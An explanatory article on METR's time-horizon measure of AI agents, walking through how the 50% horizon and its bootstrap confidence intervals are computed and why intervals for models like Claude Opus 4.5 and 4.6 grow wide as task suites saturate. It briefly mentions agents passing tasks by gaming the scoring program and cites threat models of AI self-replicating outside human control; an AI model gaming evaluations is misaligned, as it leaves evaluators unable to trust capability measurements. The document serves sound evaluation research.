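# How to Read the Confidence Intervals on AI Time-Horizon Estimates

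## What is a time horizon, and what does its confidence interval claim?

A time horizon expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of human work. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that researches the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, published a 50% time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), explains that the model could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. Stronger models have followed, including Opus 4.6, which reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. The Opus 4.5 estimate is still a useful example because METR measured that model twice, on two sets of tasks, and because the first interval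 is unusually lopsided.

Evaluators and governments watch these figures to gauge how much an AI system could do without human help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, points to dangers that require such autonomy: an AI that develops chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by itself, or one that copies itself and adapts outside human control. The paper also notes that many leading developers had committed to basing a model's safeguards on its measured capabilities. David Rein of METR told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that the threats METR worries about most depend on skill at software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, which is one reason the tasks come from those fields. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute.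 Its chart of horizons against release dates is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), credits the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Senator Bernie Sanders and others.

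### From test runs to a number

METR starts from a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that each come with written instructions and a way to score the result automatically. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from the first suite, TH1, which has 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to get a thirtyfold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

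In January METR (2026) released a second version, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks and more than twice as many lasting eight hours or longer as the first. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update behind TH2 in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

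A task's human time is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt raises the geometric mean less. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%. The people timed are also new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would be faster.

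METR deliberately leaves the rarity of the necessary skill out of its measure of human time. Filan worried to Rein that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about equally long for people who can do both, yet the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. He said models could already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but still failed at chores slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wants to capture the second kind of difficulty, which Rein roughly thinks of as the number of actions a task requires.

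METR tests agents, each of which is a language model plus software that gives it tools and keeps it going from step to step. The agent attempts each task from scratch several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's current routine. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent passed by gaming the scoring program.

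Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to the results. This success curve gives the agent's chance *p* of completing a task with human time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Fitting the curve gives both *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope is *β*, and a larger *β* means success drops more steeply as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with logarithms. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 0.8. For Opus 4.5 it was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Two points determine a curve of this shape, and the one through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons gives it a chance of about 72% on a one-hour task and still about 30% on a twenty-hour task.

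An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed with a stated probability.

### What the number does not mean

Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take a person. It does not mean that the model worked unattended for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would arrive at by trial and error. Hours also don't add up across separate jobs. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

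An agent's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. A 50% success rate could mean that the agent reliably passes half the tasks and reliably fails the others, or that each task is a coin toss, and actual results are somewhere in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the GPT-5 agent passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a particular two-hour task, because in about two cases out of three, features of the task other than its length almost entirely determine the outcome.

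The tasks are mostly software tasks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a note for METR that the same method gives fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must navigate a computer screen by sight.

### The estimate and the interval around it

The value of 4 hours 49 minutes is a point estimate, the single best-fitting value, given without its uncertainty. Much of that uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, as the GPT-5 example helps to show. If an agent always passes some tasks near its horizon and always fails others, running it again on the same tasks changes little. But another team that set out to write the same sort of tasks would have written different ones, and the curve would have crossed 50% somewhere else. To estimate how far the crossing might move, METR uses a bootstrap.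 It redraws its own tasks and runs at random many times, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

That range is the 95% confidence interval. Strictly, the 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. If METR repeatedly assembled a new suite of the same kind, tested Opus 4.5 on it and computed a new interval, the limits would differ each time, but about 95% of the intervals would contain the true horizon, provided the procedure's assumptions hold. Nobody can tell from the published interval alone whether it is one of those that do.

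Nguyen and Fithian define the "true horizon" by treating the suite as a sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The true 50% horizon is the human time at which the agent's average success rate, over all tasks in the pool with that human time, falls to one half. It therefore depends on both the agent and the pool. Kwa concedes in the note for METR that nobody has defined the pool very well, and METR thinks it likely that the tasks it added for TH1.1 come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

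Most people instead read the interval as meaning that the true horizon is 95% likely to lie inside it. That is a statement of belief about one particular range, and it requires combining the data with a prior, meaning what one believed before seeing the data. The common reading does little harm when the reader has no other important information about the model and the assumptions behind the interval are roughly right, because the two readings then lead to nearly the same practical conclusion. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, had an interval of 28 to 94 minutes in TH1. A reader who concludes that its horizon is very probably between half an hour and an hour and a half will not be far off.

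Reading the interval as a statement of belief does more harm when there is other evidence, as there was for Opus 4.5. METR thought the upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise from limited test data, The Decoder reported, so someone who read the interval this way would have taken 20 hours more seriously than METR did. When METR tested the model again on TH1.1, the estimate rose slightly, to 320 minutes, and the upper limit fell to about 12 hours. METR had expected the upper limit to move in that direction, but the two measurements are not independent, since 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1, some of them in revised form.

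The interval expresses uncertainty about a single number, the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses 50%. It is not the range of tasks that the agent can handle, as if Opus 4.5 managed two-hour tasks on a bad day and twenty-hour tasks on a good one. Values near the middle of the interval generally fit the data better than values at its ends, but a wide span of middle values is still plausible. Kwa, who helped devise the method, said he had no idea whether the true value for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

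### Reading the interval as ratios

The tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours, so METR fits its curve to the logarithm of human time. On that scale, equal steps are equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty. This makes the interval easiest to read as a pair of ratios. For Opus 4.5, the estimate is 4 hours 49 minutes, the lower limit is the estimate divided by about 2.7, and the upper limit is the estimate times about 4.2. In hours, the interval extends 3 hours below the estimate and more than 15 hours above it. Writing it as the estimate "plus or minus" half the interval's width, which is over 9 hours, would give a negative lower limit.

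Ratios also let us compare the intervals of weak and strong models fairly. The figures below are in minutes. Those for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra, and the rest from METR.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314), TH1 | 5.4 | 2.5 to 10.3 | ÷ 2.2 | × 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TH1 | 56 | 28 to 94 | ÷ 2.0 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-5, TH1 | 138 | 68 to 281 | ÷ 2.0 | × 2.0 |
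| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 289 | 109 to 1,225 | ÷ 2.7 | × 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 320 | 170 to 729 | ÷ 1.9 | × 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | about 720 | about 320 to 3,960 | ÷ 2.3 | × 5.5 |

GPT-4's interval is less than 8 minutes wide and GPT-5's is more than three and a half hours wide, but both run from about half the estimate to about twice it. According to Kwa's note for METR, a factor of about two in each direction was normal for METR's error bars until models began to outgrow the task suite. Opus 4.5's upper bound was further above its estimate than that. With the long tasks added in TH1.1, its interval returned close to a factor of two in each direction, but Opus 4.6's interval then departed from that range again.

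The top of the first Opus 4.5 interval is about 11 times the bottom, a difference of about three and a half doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the interval spans about two years of progress.

The limits also vary slightly between publications. METR's January release lists the same estimate of 289 minutes with an upper limit of 1,268 minutes in one place and 1,285 in another, while the original announcement gave 1,225. Fresh random redraws probably account for the difference, so these limits aren't precise to the minute. The point estimate isn't either. It rose by 11% between the two suites, and in March METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Both changes are small compared with an interval that runs from the estimate divided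 by 2.7 to the estimate times 4.2.

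## How is the interval calculated, and why is it widest for the strongest models?

METR fits a separate success curve for each agent, using only that agent's results. How GPT-5 did on a task therefore has no effect on the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. METR writes the curve as

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

This is the logarithmic form of the success curve from the previous section, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0.

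To find *h* and *β*, METR looks for the pair of values that would have made the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. In practice it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

*w* × (*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*))

Here *S* is the share of runs the agent passed on a task, *p* is the chance of passing that the curve gives it, and *w* is the task's weight. Confident mistakes get the largest penalties. If the curve gives the agent a 99% chance on a task that it always fails, the term in brackets is log 0.01, or about −4.6. If the curve gives it a 60% chance, the term is log 0.4, or only about −0.9.

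Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Families range from a single task to 20 similar ones. In a family of 16, each task counts a quarter as much as a task that is alone in its family, so the whole family counts as four tasks. An agent that passes one task in a family tends to pass the others, so the later ones add little information. METR found that leaving out the weighting changes the horizons by less than 10%.

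### Redrawing the suite

METR's bootstrap redraws the suite in stages. TH1.1 has 79 families by Nguyen and Fithian's count, and one redraw of it goes like this:

1. Pick a family at random, put it back and pick again, until there are 79 picks.
2. Within each picked family, pick tasks in the same way, as many as the family has.
3. For each picked task, pick from the agent's runs in the same way, as many as the agent made.
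4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and write down the new *h*.

METR repeats this many times and sorts the values of *h*. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile, the value with 2.5% of the results below it, and the upper limit is the 97.5th. With 1,000 redraws, the interval leaves out the 25 lowest and 25 highest values.

Each redraw picks families with replacement, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. On average, about 29 of the 79 are missing. The refitted horizon is longer when the missing families include the tasks the agent failed. It is shorter when they include the agent's best successes. A wide interval means that the horizon depends heavily on which families happen to be drawn.

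### Why more runs do not help much

Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks, all from different families, eight times each. It passes every run on five of the tasks and fails every run on the other five, so its success rate over the 80 runs is 50%.

Treating those runs as 80 independent coin tosses would give a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or about 5.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 11 points either way, for a range of 39% to 61%.

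The bootstrap gives a far wider range. Each of its ten picks is equally likely to be a solved task or an unsolved one, so the number of solved tasks varies like the number of heads in ten tosses. Excluding the extreme 2.5% at each end leaves a range of two to eight solved tasks, or 20% to 80%. The third stage of the redraw doesn't change this, because redrawing from eight passes always gives eight passes. If the agent had made 80 runs per task instead of eight, the coin-toss margin would shrink to about 3.5 points, but the bootstrap range would still be 20% to 80%.

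Actual agents are less extreme than this. GPT-5 always passes about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If we treat each run of a mixed task as a coin toss, ten tasks with this split and eight runs each give a margin of about 26 points. Six runs per task would barely widen the margin, and unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 25. Using forty tasks instead of ten would halve the 26-point margin.

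Nguyen and Fithian tested the independence assumption on 26 AI models and the tasks of TH1.1 by checking how often a model's runs on a task all passed or all failed. Many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, so about 60% of the sets of runs would have been unanimous even if the fitted curves were right and the runs independent. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks that take humans the same time differ a great deal in how hard they are for an AI, and repeated runs on one task mostly give the same result as the first. Nguyen and Fithian therefore allow runs on the same task to be correlated in their own statistical model, which gives extra runs less influence.

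The same reasoning applies to the first stage of the redraw, which samples families. If the ten tasks came in five pairs, and both tasks in a pair always passed or failed together, the ten would carry only as much information as five separate tasks. The margin would grow by a factor of about 1.4. A bootstrap that redrew tasks but not families would not include this increase.

### From success rates to hours

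An error in the success rate turns into an error in hours through the slope. For any success rate *p*, the human time at which the curve reaches it is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons in TH1, 289 and 27 minutes, together imply a slope of about 0.58.

Suppose that bad luck in the choice of tasks has made Opus 4.5 look slightly too weak, and that its true success rate on 289-minute tasks is 60% instead of 50%. If the slope stays the same, the true horizon is 289 × (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.58) minutes, or roughly 9 hours 40 minutes, which is about twice the estimate. If the true rate is 40%, the true horizon is about half the estimate. An error of ten percentage points in either direction therefore changes the horizon by a factor of about two, which was the usual size of METR's error bars. If the slope were twice as steep, the same error would change the horizon by a factor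 of only about 1.4.

The slopes are shallow partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep curve gives a strong model almost certain success on a task of a few minutes, so a single failure there makes the fit much worse. METR explains that even a 90% success rate on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% can noticeably flatten the fitted curve.

In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. These results were better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without the easy failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50% sooner. Opus 4.6 was the only model METR examined whose horizon fell much in this check. Its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths, where there were few tasks to constrain the curve. Its estimate also changes with the shape of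 the curve, and the published interval leaves out this source of error.

### Saturation and the long upper side

Saturation occurs when a model solves nearly all the tasks in a suite, leaving too few hard ones to locate the model's limit. To see how this affects the interval, suppose that many one-hour tasks firmly establish the agent's success rate at that length as 80%, and that the only longer tasks are the ten 16-hour ones. The curve then has to pass through 80% at one hour and, at 16 hours, through the share of the ten tasks that the agent solves.

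| 16-hour tasks solved, out of ten | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 5.6 hours |
| 4 | 8.5 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 50 hours |
| 7 | about 1,250 hours |
| 8 | none, because the curve stays flat at 80% |

If the agent solves five tasks, the estimate is 16 hours. Solving one fewer roughly halves the estimate, and solving one more triples it. Each additional success flattens the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% further beyond the longest task. The lower end is more limited, because the agent's 80% success rate on one-hour tasks keeps the 50% point well above one hour. The bootstrap range from the earlier example, two to eight solved tasks, would here give an interval from 4 hours to no upper limit.

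METR's fits vary less than this because they use more than 200 tasks, many of them between one and 16 hours long, but they are lopsided in the same direction. A redraw that leaves out a strong model's failures can raise its horizon by a large factor, while one that leaves out its successes lowers it by a smaller factor. This asymmetry is present even on the logarithmic scale, so it adds to the asymmetry that comes from converting ratios into hours.

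A horizon of about an hour is much easier to estimate. A model with that horizon passes most tasks of a few minutes and fails most tasks of many hours, so results on both sides constrain where its curve crosses 50%. The longest task in either of METR's first two suites takes a person 30 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, and a curve with that horizon and Opus 4.5's slope gives about a 12% chance of success on a 30-hour task. With a horizon of 12 hours, like that of Opus 4.6, the chance is still about 37%. Neither suite has a task long enough that such a model would fail it almost every time.

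Saturation depends on how an agent compares with the suite, so it can happen at any task length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a case at the scale of minutes. In this test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra must answer without writing out its reasoning, which makes its horizon much shorter. Astra came close to saturating that suite too, and the estimate is only a rough range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The top of the full range is 7.5 times the bottom. For GPT-5 in TH1, that ratio was only about 4, although its horizon was more than two hours.

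### The intervals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6

The table below adds two ratios to the published figures: the upper limit divided by the lower limit, and the upper limit divided by 30 hours, the length of the longest task. The first row for Opus 4.6 comes from AIgazine, the second from Cotra, and the rest of the rows from METR.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ longest task |
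|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 0.9 h | 0.5 to 1.6 h | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2.3 h | 1.1 to 4.7 h | 4.1 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4.8 h | 1.8 to 20.4 h | 11 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 h | 2.8 to 12.2 h | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | TH1.1 | 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h | 16 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after correction | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 | 2.2 |

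The ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit stays near 4 as long as the upper limit is well within the range of task lengths. It jumps when the upper limit approaches or exceeds the length of the longest task. The two rows for Opus 4.5 are the most useful comparison because only the task suite differs between them.

The original tasks were too short for the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks that determined the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 kept the number of very short tasks at 66, raised the main group of longer software tasks from 97 to 157, and cut the machine-learning research problems from seven to five. The increase in tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, mattered most for the strongest models.

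In METR's January comparison, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The limit in the original announcement was slightly lower, at 4.2 times. Sampling theory explains much of the change. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so going from 14 long tasks to 31 should shrink them by a factor of about 1.5. On the logarithmic scale, the lower part of the interval shrank by about that much and the upper part by about 1.8. It makes sense that the upper part shrank more, because with more long tasks, a redraw is less likely to leave out nearly all of the model's failures. However, this comparison covers only one model, and the tasks themselves changed as well as their number.

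The improvement lasted only a few weeks for the best model available. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. AIgazine reported that the first published estimate was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. After METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimate was about 12 hours and the interval 5.3 to 66 hours. The correction reduced the lower limit by less than an hour and the upper limit by about 32 hours, or a third. Such a large shift from a modest change in the fitting procedure shows that the data constrained the upper limit only loosely.

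Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with an estimated human time above eight hours. (METR's count of 31 also includes tasks of exactly eight hours and other kinds of work.) Opus 4.6 solved four of the 19 reliably, ten some of the time, and five never. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and wrote that it had become very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

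A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks in TH1.1, about 15% of its 228 tasks, to see whether models had an advantage on tasks that anyone can read. The 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the difference came from the machine-learning research problems, which METR rates at eight hours each. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a small number of tasks can influence a horizon. Opus 4.6 does seem especially good at optimisation, which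 these problems involve, and a suite with fewer of them would have given it a shorter horizon. The lower figure, 7 hours 11 minutes, is well inside the published interval, as it should be if the bootstrap captures the effect of which tasks happen to be in the suite.

### What an upper limit of 66 hours means

No task in TH1.1 takes close to 66 hours. The bootstrap redraws existing tasks and can't produce longer ones, so every value of *h* above 30 hours comes from extending a fitted curve past the last data point. These values depend on success continuing to fall along the same curve, which Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect in advance. Longer tasks might be unusually hard for AI models, or hardly any harder than 30-hour ones.

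The lower limit for Opus 4.6 is therefore more trustworthy than the upper one. The lower limit is 5.3 hours, and METR has run tasks around that length, so it is decent evidence that the horizon is longer than about five hours. The upper limit, 66 hours, mainly shows that the suite can't rule out a very long horizon. It would be a mistake to treat 66 hours as a level the model may well have reached, or to report the interval's midpoint, about 36 hours, as a typical value.

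On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Sixteen hours is a little over half the length of the longest task. The table suggests that an interval can become very wide even when the estimate is below 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had an estimate of 12 hours, but its upper limit was more than twice the length of the longest task. For TH1.1 estimates above 16 hours, it is safer to quote the lower limit and say that the model is too capable for the suite to measure reliably.

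### What longer tasks cost

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but they are expensive, in large part because of the human time they require. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task usually gets about four human attempts. That means four hours of skilled work to get one data point from a one-hour task, and 120 hours, or three full working weeks, to get one from a 30-hour task. A failed attempt doesn't contribute to that data point, even if it lasted 25 hours.

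A suite for measuring models with horizons of several days would need many such tasks. Thirty tasks of 100 hours each, with four attempts at each, would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's full-time work. Each time the best horizon doubles, the tasks need to be twice as long, so METR would need twice as many hours to time the same number of tasks and attempts, just to keep the intervals from getting wider. Narrowing the intervals would take even more hours, because halving a random error takes about four times as many tasks.

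METR can avoid some of this expense by relying on expert estimates, and according to Cotra it does so more often for long tasks than for short ones. The standard bootstrap treats these estimates as exact, so the interval leaves out their uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that adding the uncertainty in human times makes the intervals about 14% wider.

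Testing the agents takes up staff time too. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each evaluation. In theory these should finish in about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers need time to check suspicious runs.

Money can't solve every problem with long tasks. METR wants each task to be one coherent piece of work that people could not easily divide among themselves, but large projects tend to be divisible. Cotra compares debugging one failing test, which takes about an hour and is hard to share, with software projects that take months, which a team can usually split into parts and work on side by side. At that length, it becomes unclear whether a suite contains a month-long task or a collection of shorter ones. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring such work by the calendar time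 a large team would need. In March, she suspected that METR might struggle to build enough suitable tasks to keep up with the models for the rest of 2026.

METR reported results on the longer tasks of TH2 in November. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On TH1.1, an estimate of 27 hours would have been far above the 16-hour line and close to the length of the longest task, with almost no results from longer tasks to constrain the curve. On a suite with much longer tasks, the same estimate can fall between successes on shorter tasks and failures on longer ones, as the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in TH1.

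The interval's width depends on how many TH2 tasks are well above 27 hours, how many different families they come from, and how often the models fail them. Dividing 27 hours by Opus 4.6's 12 hours is not a valid measure of progress between the models, because the two estimates come from different tasks. Even within TH1.1, the interval for Opus 4.6 includes 27 hours.

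## What uncertainty do the published intervals leave out?

METR's bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and runs, and keeps everything else fixed, including each task's human completion time, the shape of the success curve, the rule for scoring runs in which the agent cheated, and the software around the model. An error in any of these shifts the estimates from all the resamples in the same direction. The interval shifts with them, and its width gives little sign of the error.

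METR found and corrected an error of this kind on 3 March 2026. To find the horizon *h* and the slope *β*, METR meant to look for the values that best fit an agent's passes and failures. Its code looked instead for the values that maximised

10 × fit − *β*²

The second term is a penalty on steep curves, and it made every fitted curve a little too shallow. Alexander Barry, who analyzed the mistake for METR, found that it raised the horizon estimates of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so they fix the left part of its curve at high success rates, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so they fix the right part of the curve at low success rates, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent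 models' 50% horizons by up to about 20%.

Every redraw used the same penalty, so the mistake shifted the interval's limits as well as the estimate. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 still lay inside the old interval.

### Other curves through the same results

The choice of curve is harder to judge than the unintended penalty, which was clearly a mistake. Several shapes are reasonable, and some are less sensitive than METR's to occasional failures on very easy tasks.

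Barry refitted the results of 20 models with eleven alternative methods. One gives all models the same slope. Another caps the success rate at 99.5%, because people also fail about one trivial task in 100 or 200. Others replace the formula with one that allows more failures on easy tasks, or just average the success rate over tasks of similar length. Barry wanted to show the range of possible results, did not spend long on each method, and warned that some might contain mistakes.

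For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most other recent models were less sensitive to the choice of method. Where the alternative methods changed a recent model's horizon, they mostly shortened it, by up to 35%.

To see which curve predicts best, Barry left out one task family at a time, refitted each curve to the remaining results and used it to predict the models' success on the missing family. The curve with one slope shared by all models had the lowest error on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for every model apparently adds more noise than it removes. Several other curves, including METR's, did nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish which shape is correct. But with the shared slope, Barry's figures imply a horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, about 30% below the published 12 hours.

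### Leaving out the public tasks

Some critics worry that models may have seen the tasks, or their solutions, during training. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin identified 35 of the task families in METR's first suite. Eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Witkin concluded that this would have inflated the models' results.

Barry checked directly for memorisation by recalculating the horizons without the 34 public tasks in TH1.1. If models had generally memorised those tasks, removing them should have shortened almost every horizon, but most changed only slightly, and some rose. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the removed tasks included the machine-learning research problems.

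That drop is large, but the interval allows for it because the bootstrap regularly draws suites with few or none of the research problems. The bootstrap does not similarly account for the possibility that the curve itself is wrong.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption with two statistical models of their own, using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

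The first replaces the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve assembled from smooth pieces. The odds that an AI passes a task of human time *t* are given by

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log *t*)

where *α* is the AI's ability and *f* is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty. All 26 AIs share the same *f* and the same *β*, so all their results help to determine its shape.

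The second model uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. It estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, from which questions each student answered correctly. Here the tasks are the questions and the AIs are the students. A task's difficulty is the value that *f* gives for its human time, plus a deviation for its family and another for the task itself. If nearly every AI passes a task that takes people two hours, the model treats that task as easy for AIs despite its length.

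In both models, difficulty for an AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

When an AI's success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer, small errors in that rate can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an AI passes 55% of 2-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, and its success rate falls evenly between them on a logarithmic scale of task length. Its 50% horizon is then about 8 minutes. If the true success rates are five percentage points higher, the horizon is 30 minutes, and if they are five points lower, it is 2 minutes.

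METR's formula can't fit such a stretch, so the point where its curve crosses 50% depends heavily on results for much shorter and much longer tasks. The bootstrap refits the same formula every time. Its interval therefore measures how much that crossing moves when the tasks change, but not how far it may be from the task length at which the agent's success rate is really 50%. Nguyen and Fithian looked closely at six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

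The evidence for the new models is good overall but weaker for individual AIs. Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both their models scored better than METR's shared-slope version on all twelve accuracy measures, mainly because they made better predictions for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

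For the strongest AIs, all three curves nearly coincide, so this work gives no reason to revise the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's figures also follow the abilities from the item-response model almost perfectly once both are on the same scale. METR's method seems to measure the ability of these AIs well but to convert it incorrectly into minutes of human work.

### Errors in the human times

Witkin also objected that METR holds the human times fixed when it computes its intervals, and argued that intervals for the human times would be enormous. According to Witkin, the first suite had 286 successful timings for 97 longer software tasks, about three per task, and METR's employees recruited the timed participants mainly through their professional networks.

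Witkin is right that the bootstrap treats the human times as exact. How much this matters depends on whether the errors in those times are independent across tasks or shared by many of them.

Barry estimated the independent part from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, as estimated from all the successful attempts. If a task truly takes three hours, four out of five timings should fall between one and nine hours. Barry's noise model implies that the average of three successful timings will be within a factor of about 1.8 in four cases out of five. Expert estimates are noisier. On tasks that had both an estimate and later successful timings, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

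When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, the intervals widened by only 14%, because independent errors partly cancel over more than 200 tasks. Witkin had expected a much larger increase. If the 14% refers to width on the logarithmic scale, an interval that ran from half to twice the estimate would now run from the estimate divided by 2.2 to the estimate times 2.2.

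Random noise in the recorded times can also shift the estimate itself. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. A task that really takes 10 hours may be recorded as a 25-hour task, and an agent that passes it gets credit for a 25-hour success. This flattens the curve and lengthens the horizon, mostly for models strong enough to pass the longest tasks.

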